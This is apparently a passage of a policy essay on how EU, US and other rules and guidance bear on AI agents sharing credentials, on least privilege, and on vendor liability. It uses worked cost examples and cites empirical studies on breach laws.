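Makers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The product requirements start in December 2027. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that these requirements generally won't cover a product placed on the market before then unless its maker substantially modifies it.

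According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, the act covers software products and the remote processing they depend on. A service that customers use only through a browser may not be covered. Vault installed on a company's own servers is therefore more likely to be covered than the hosted version, although cloud providers have their own duties under NIS2.

A vendor can charge for a secure default. For example, it could deliver a secrets manager with separate identities switched on and charge $72.92 a month for each identity.

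The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include automatic logging and suitable cybersecurity. This need not lead to separate credentials, because the agent's own program can record its actions even if the database's logs show only a shared account. That record is little help if someone steals the shared credentials and uses them without going through the agent. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also protect those models, but this requirement does not determine how a customer's agents log in to a database.

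### Guidance and sector rules in the United States

NIST published the draft paper on agent identity, and in 2026 it launched a wider initiative on agent standards. It sets standards but does not regulate private companies, so a company can ignore its guidance without breaking a law. A court may still consider the guidance when deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

Some American industries have binding rules on access. The health privacy rules known as HIPAA require hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to give each user a unique name or number, and define a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". It is unclear whether an agent counts as an entity. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires lenders, tax preparers and other non-bank financial companies to limit authorised users to the customer information they need. New York's financial regulator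 requires the companies it licenses to review access privileges at least once a year and remove those that are no longer necessary.

Outside such industries, companies mostly face general duties of reasonable security and state breach notification laws. The example firm could run all 50 agents on one account without breaking a specific federal rule, but after a breach it would have trouble arguing that this was reasonable.

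### Who is responsible for least privilege

The Singapore Consensus is a set of AI safety research priorities that researchers, companies and government bodies from 13 countries helped write. Its 2026 edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report divides responsibility as follows.

| Party | Permissions and runtime | Identity |
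|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Limit permissions to the current task and check tool access before each action | Build the system that issues credentials and records who authorised the agent |
| Company deploying the agent | Adapt the limits to its own use and require fresh approval for anything outside them | Manage credentials over their lifetime |
| Cloud platform | Provide runtimes with restricted files and network access | Tie credentials to the runtime so they don't work elsewhere |

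Whoever controls the product is responsible for enforcing a separate runtime. If the example firm buys a finished support agent, the vendor is responsible; if it builds the agent, the firm and its cloud platform are. This division makes sense because a customer can't inspect a vendor's servers and a vendor doesn't know which records the customer's agent needs. But it doesn't determine who pays for the separate runtime. A cloud platform could meet its responsibilities by offering separate runtimes at a price so high that customers choose shared ones.

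DORA and the NIS2 regulation already require least privilege from the companies they cover, whether the access belongs to an AI agent or an ordinary program. Bengio and colleagues write that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation", which is true of the guidance on agents they discuss.

Chinese guidance is more specific in places. According to Bengio and colleagues, China's industry ministry recommends that agents never use administrator privileges, and the country's internet regulator has called for a central registry of agents. A registry could help outsiders identify an agent, but it would not show whether that agent shares a database password with other agents.

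### Five agents on one account

Suppose five of the example firm's agents share an account that can read customer records, issue refunds and send email. Each agent needs only one or two of these permissions. The firm's industry and customers determine which rules apply.

| Rule | When it covers the firm | Effect on the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| DORA technical standard | The firm is a bank, insurer or other financial company | Forbids the excess permissions and probably the sharing |
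| NIS2 regulation | The firm is a cloud provider, online marketplace or similar business | Forbids the excess permissions and probably the sharing |
| PCI DSS | The records include card numbers | Forbids the excess permissions; may allow sharing as an approved exception |
| NIS2 general duty | The firm is in another listed sector | Requires a justification based on risk |
| GDPR | The firm does business with people in the EU | Requires a justification, and matters again after a breach |
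| State notification laws | The customers live in the United States | Matter only after a breach |
| NIST, Singapore and PCI guidance on AI | Always, as advice | Forbids nothing, but may influence a court after a breach |

The case against this shared account rests mainly on least privilege, because the five agents do different jobs. If they were five copies of the same support agent, each would need everything the account could do. The firm would then comply with least privilege, and only the less certain rules on unique identities could still prohibit the sharing. That result is reasonable because sharing an account does less harm when the agents are identical.

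If the firm has to justify keeping its agents on a shared account, the extra cost of separate accounts would be a weak reason if the shared account exposed thousands of customers. A plan to separate the agents by a fixed date, and to switch off refunds until then, would be much easier to defend.

Sharing can also make a breach more expensive to disclose. If an attacker hijacks the support agent for a week and only the database log is available, the firm may have to treat every record that the shared account opened as stolen. If that means notifying 180,000 more people at $2 each, sharing adds $360,000, close to the $400,000 that would make isolation pay for itself in the earlier example.

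### Whether such rules change what companies do

Data breach notification laws have modestly reduced identity theft. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009 across American states, which adopted these laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security, but customers who received a notice could also have protected themselves by freezing their credit. The study can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that disclosure laws would lead companies to isolate agents.

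Security spending made under outside pressure may also be less useful than spending a company chooses for itself. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that American healthcare organisations that invested before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested after one, but the benefit was smaller when the investment came under external pressure. Organisations that invest voluntarily may be better managed in other ways, which would exaggerate the difference.

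A rule that rewards one control can lead companies to neglect others. Many American data breach notification laws exempt encrypted data, which gives hospitals a reason to buy encryption software. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) found that hospitals with such software did not have fewer publicised data losses overall. They had more losses from fraud and missing equipment, perhaps because they became less careful about access by their own staff. Similarly, if a law rewarded firms only for giving each agent a separate identity, a firm could comply with 50 agents that all fetch the same password.

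Companies can also pass an audit and then fall out of compliance. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, reported in its *2020 Payment Security Report* that 27.9% of the organisations it studied in 2019 were fully compliant at an interim check, down from 52.5% in 2017. Missing one minor requirement rules out full compliance, so these figures do not show how many organisations had serious gaps.

None of these studies covers agents or service accounts. A researcher could test the effect more directly using the PCI requirement that became mandatory in March 2025, by comparing service accounts that fall under the standard with those that don't, within companies that handle card data, before and after the deadline. If permissions narrowed only on the covered accounts, the requirement was probably the cause. The comparison would need to start well before the deadline, because the Council published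 the requirement three years earlier and some companies would have complied early.

### Objections and possible replies

A company can comply on paper by copying the same business justification into the file of every shared account. An auditor who checks only that the file exists would approve it. In EMA's survey, about a third of large companies required unique agent identities but did not consistently enforce the rule.

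Regulators could avoid some of this by testing results. They might require a company to show that it can stop any one agent within 15 minutes without stopping the others, and to list every system that agent's credentials give access to. With a shared key, the example firm would fail this test even if its paperwork were good. But this kind of audit costs more than reading a file, because the auditor has to choose the agents and watch the test. Companies also know less precisely in advance what they must build.

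Fixed costs are a problem for small firms. If a secrets manager and the labour to run it cost $30,000 a year, the example firm pays $600 for each of its 50 agents, while a firm with three agents pays $10,000 for each. DORA has a simplified regime for some smaller financial companies, but Springlex's *Article 33 Access Control* shows that this regime still requires least privilege and user identification. Keeping these requirements seems right, because a small firm can hold many customer records. A general exemption would make more sense if it depended on what a firm's agents can access rather than how many people it employs.

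A law could also move the fixed cost to vendors by requiring them to include separate identities, basic logs and revocation in the standard price. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers to provide security updates free of charge, with an exception for tailor-made products.

Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. PCI DSS still offers a 90-day password change as one way to protect accounts that rely on a password alone, although NIST has advised against routine password changes since 2017. A jPOS article on agents and payment security recommends a dedicated machine and separate accounts for each agent, without waiting for the standard to be updated. Rules about results should last longer, since the ability to stop one agent will matter whether agents use API keys or something else.

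Delaying regulation can also reward companies for putting off compliance. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules by 16 months only days before they were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, which gave an advantage to those that had waited. If companies expect further delays, more of them will wait next time.

A safe harbour rewards companies that adopt good controls by reducing their liability after a breach. Ohio, for example, gives companies a defence against some lawsuits if they reasonably followed a recognised framework such as NIST's. If a safe harbour removed an isolated firm's entire share of the loss in the earlier example, isolation would save a firm money if it bore more than 67% of losses under ordinary law, instead of more than 83%. A firm that bears half would still choose sharing, which would cost it $30,000 a year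 in expected losses, over isolation, which would cost $40,000. Customers who suffered harm despite the isolation would also lose compensation.

### When the vendor would be liable

A vendor that charges openly for each identity is unlikely to be liable when a customer who knew the price chose to share one identity among several agents. Software contracts also usually cap what a vendor owes, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. People whose records leaked would normally have a stronger claim against the firm that deployed the agents than against the vendor.

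The vendor's position is weaker if it hid the risk or left customers no safe option. If a vendor offers only tokens that control a whole account, describes them as suitable for a single task, and knows that customers believe this, a customer could argue that the product was defective or the description misleading. Railway's dispute with PocketOS came close to this, although Railway did offer narrower tokens. A vendor that stores its customers' credentials and loses them, as Salesloft did, is even more exposed to liability because the failure happened on its own systems.

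Pricing could become relevant through the duty to warn. Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, a regulator could argue that a vendor should have foreseen sharing and warned customers about it, citing a statement like Zamora Carreras's about how often Vault customers group programs. The vendor could probably meet that duty with a clear warning, without changing its price.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, so the example firm could not use the directive to recover its own losses. They can claim only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data they do not use professionally. A customer might have a claim if an agent permanently deleted their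 family photographs, but would have to rely on data protection law if their address leaked.

The economic case for vendor liability is broader than the legal one, since a vendor can often encourage isolation cheaply by cutting a fee. In the earlier Vault example, separating ten agents took $1,000 of labour and prevented $5,000 of expected losses, but the licence fees were $7,875. Suppose the firm bears $2,000 of those losses and its customers bear $3,000. The firm would then pay at most $1,000 in fees to separate the agents, so the vendor could earn at most $1,000 by offering a discount. If the vendor were liable for the customers' losses, the same discount would be worth $4,000 to it, made up of $1,000 in fees and $3,000 in avoided liability.

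Making the firm liable for the $3,000 would work as well in this example, because the firm would then pay up to $4,000 in fees. Vendor liability is more useful when the firm could not afford to compensate its customers, or when the vendor understands the danger of a shared identity much better than the firm does.
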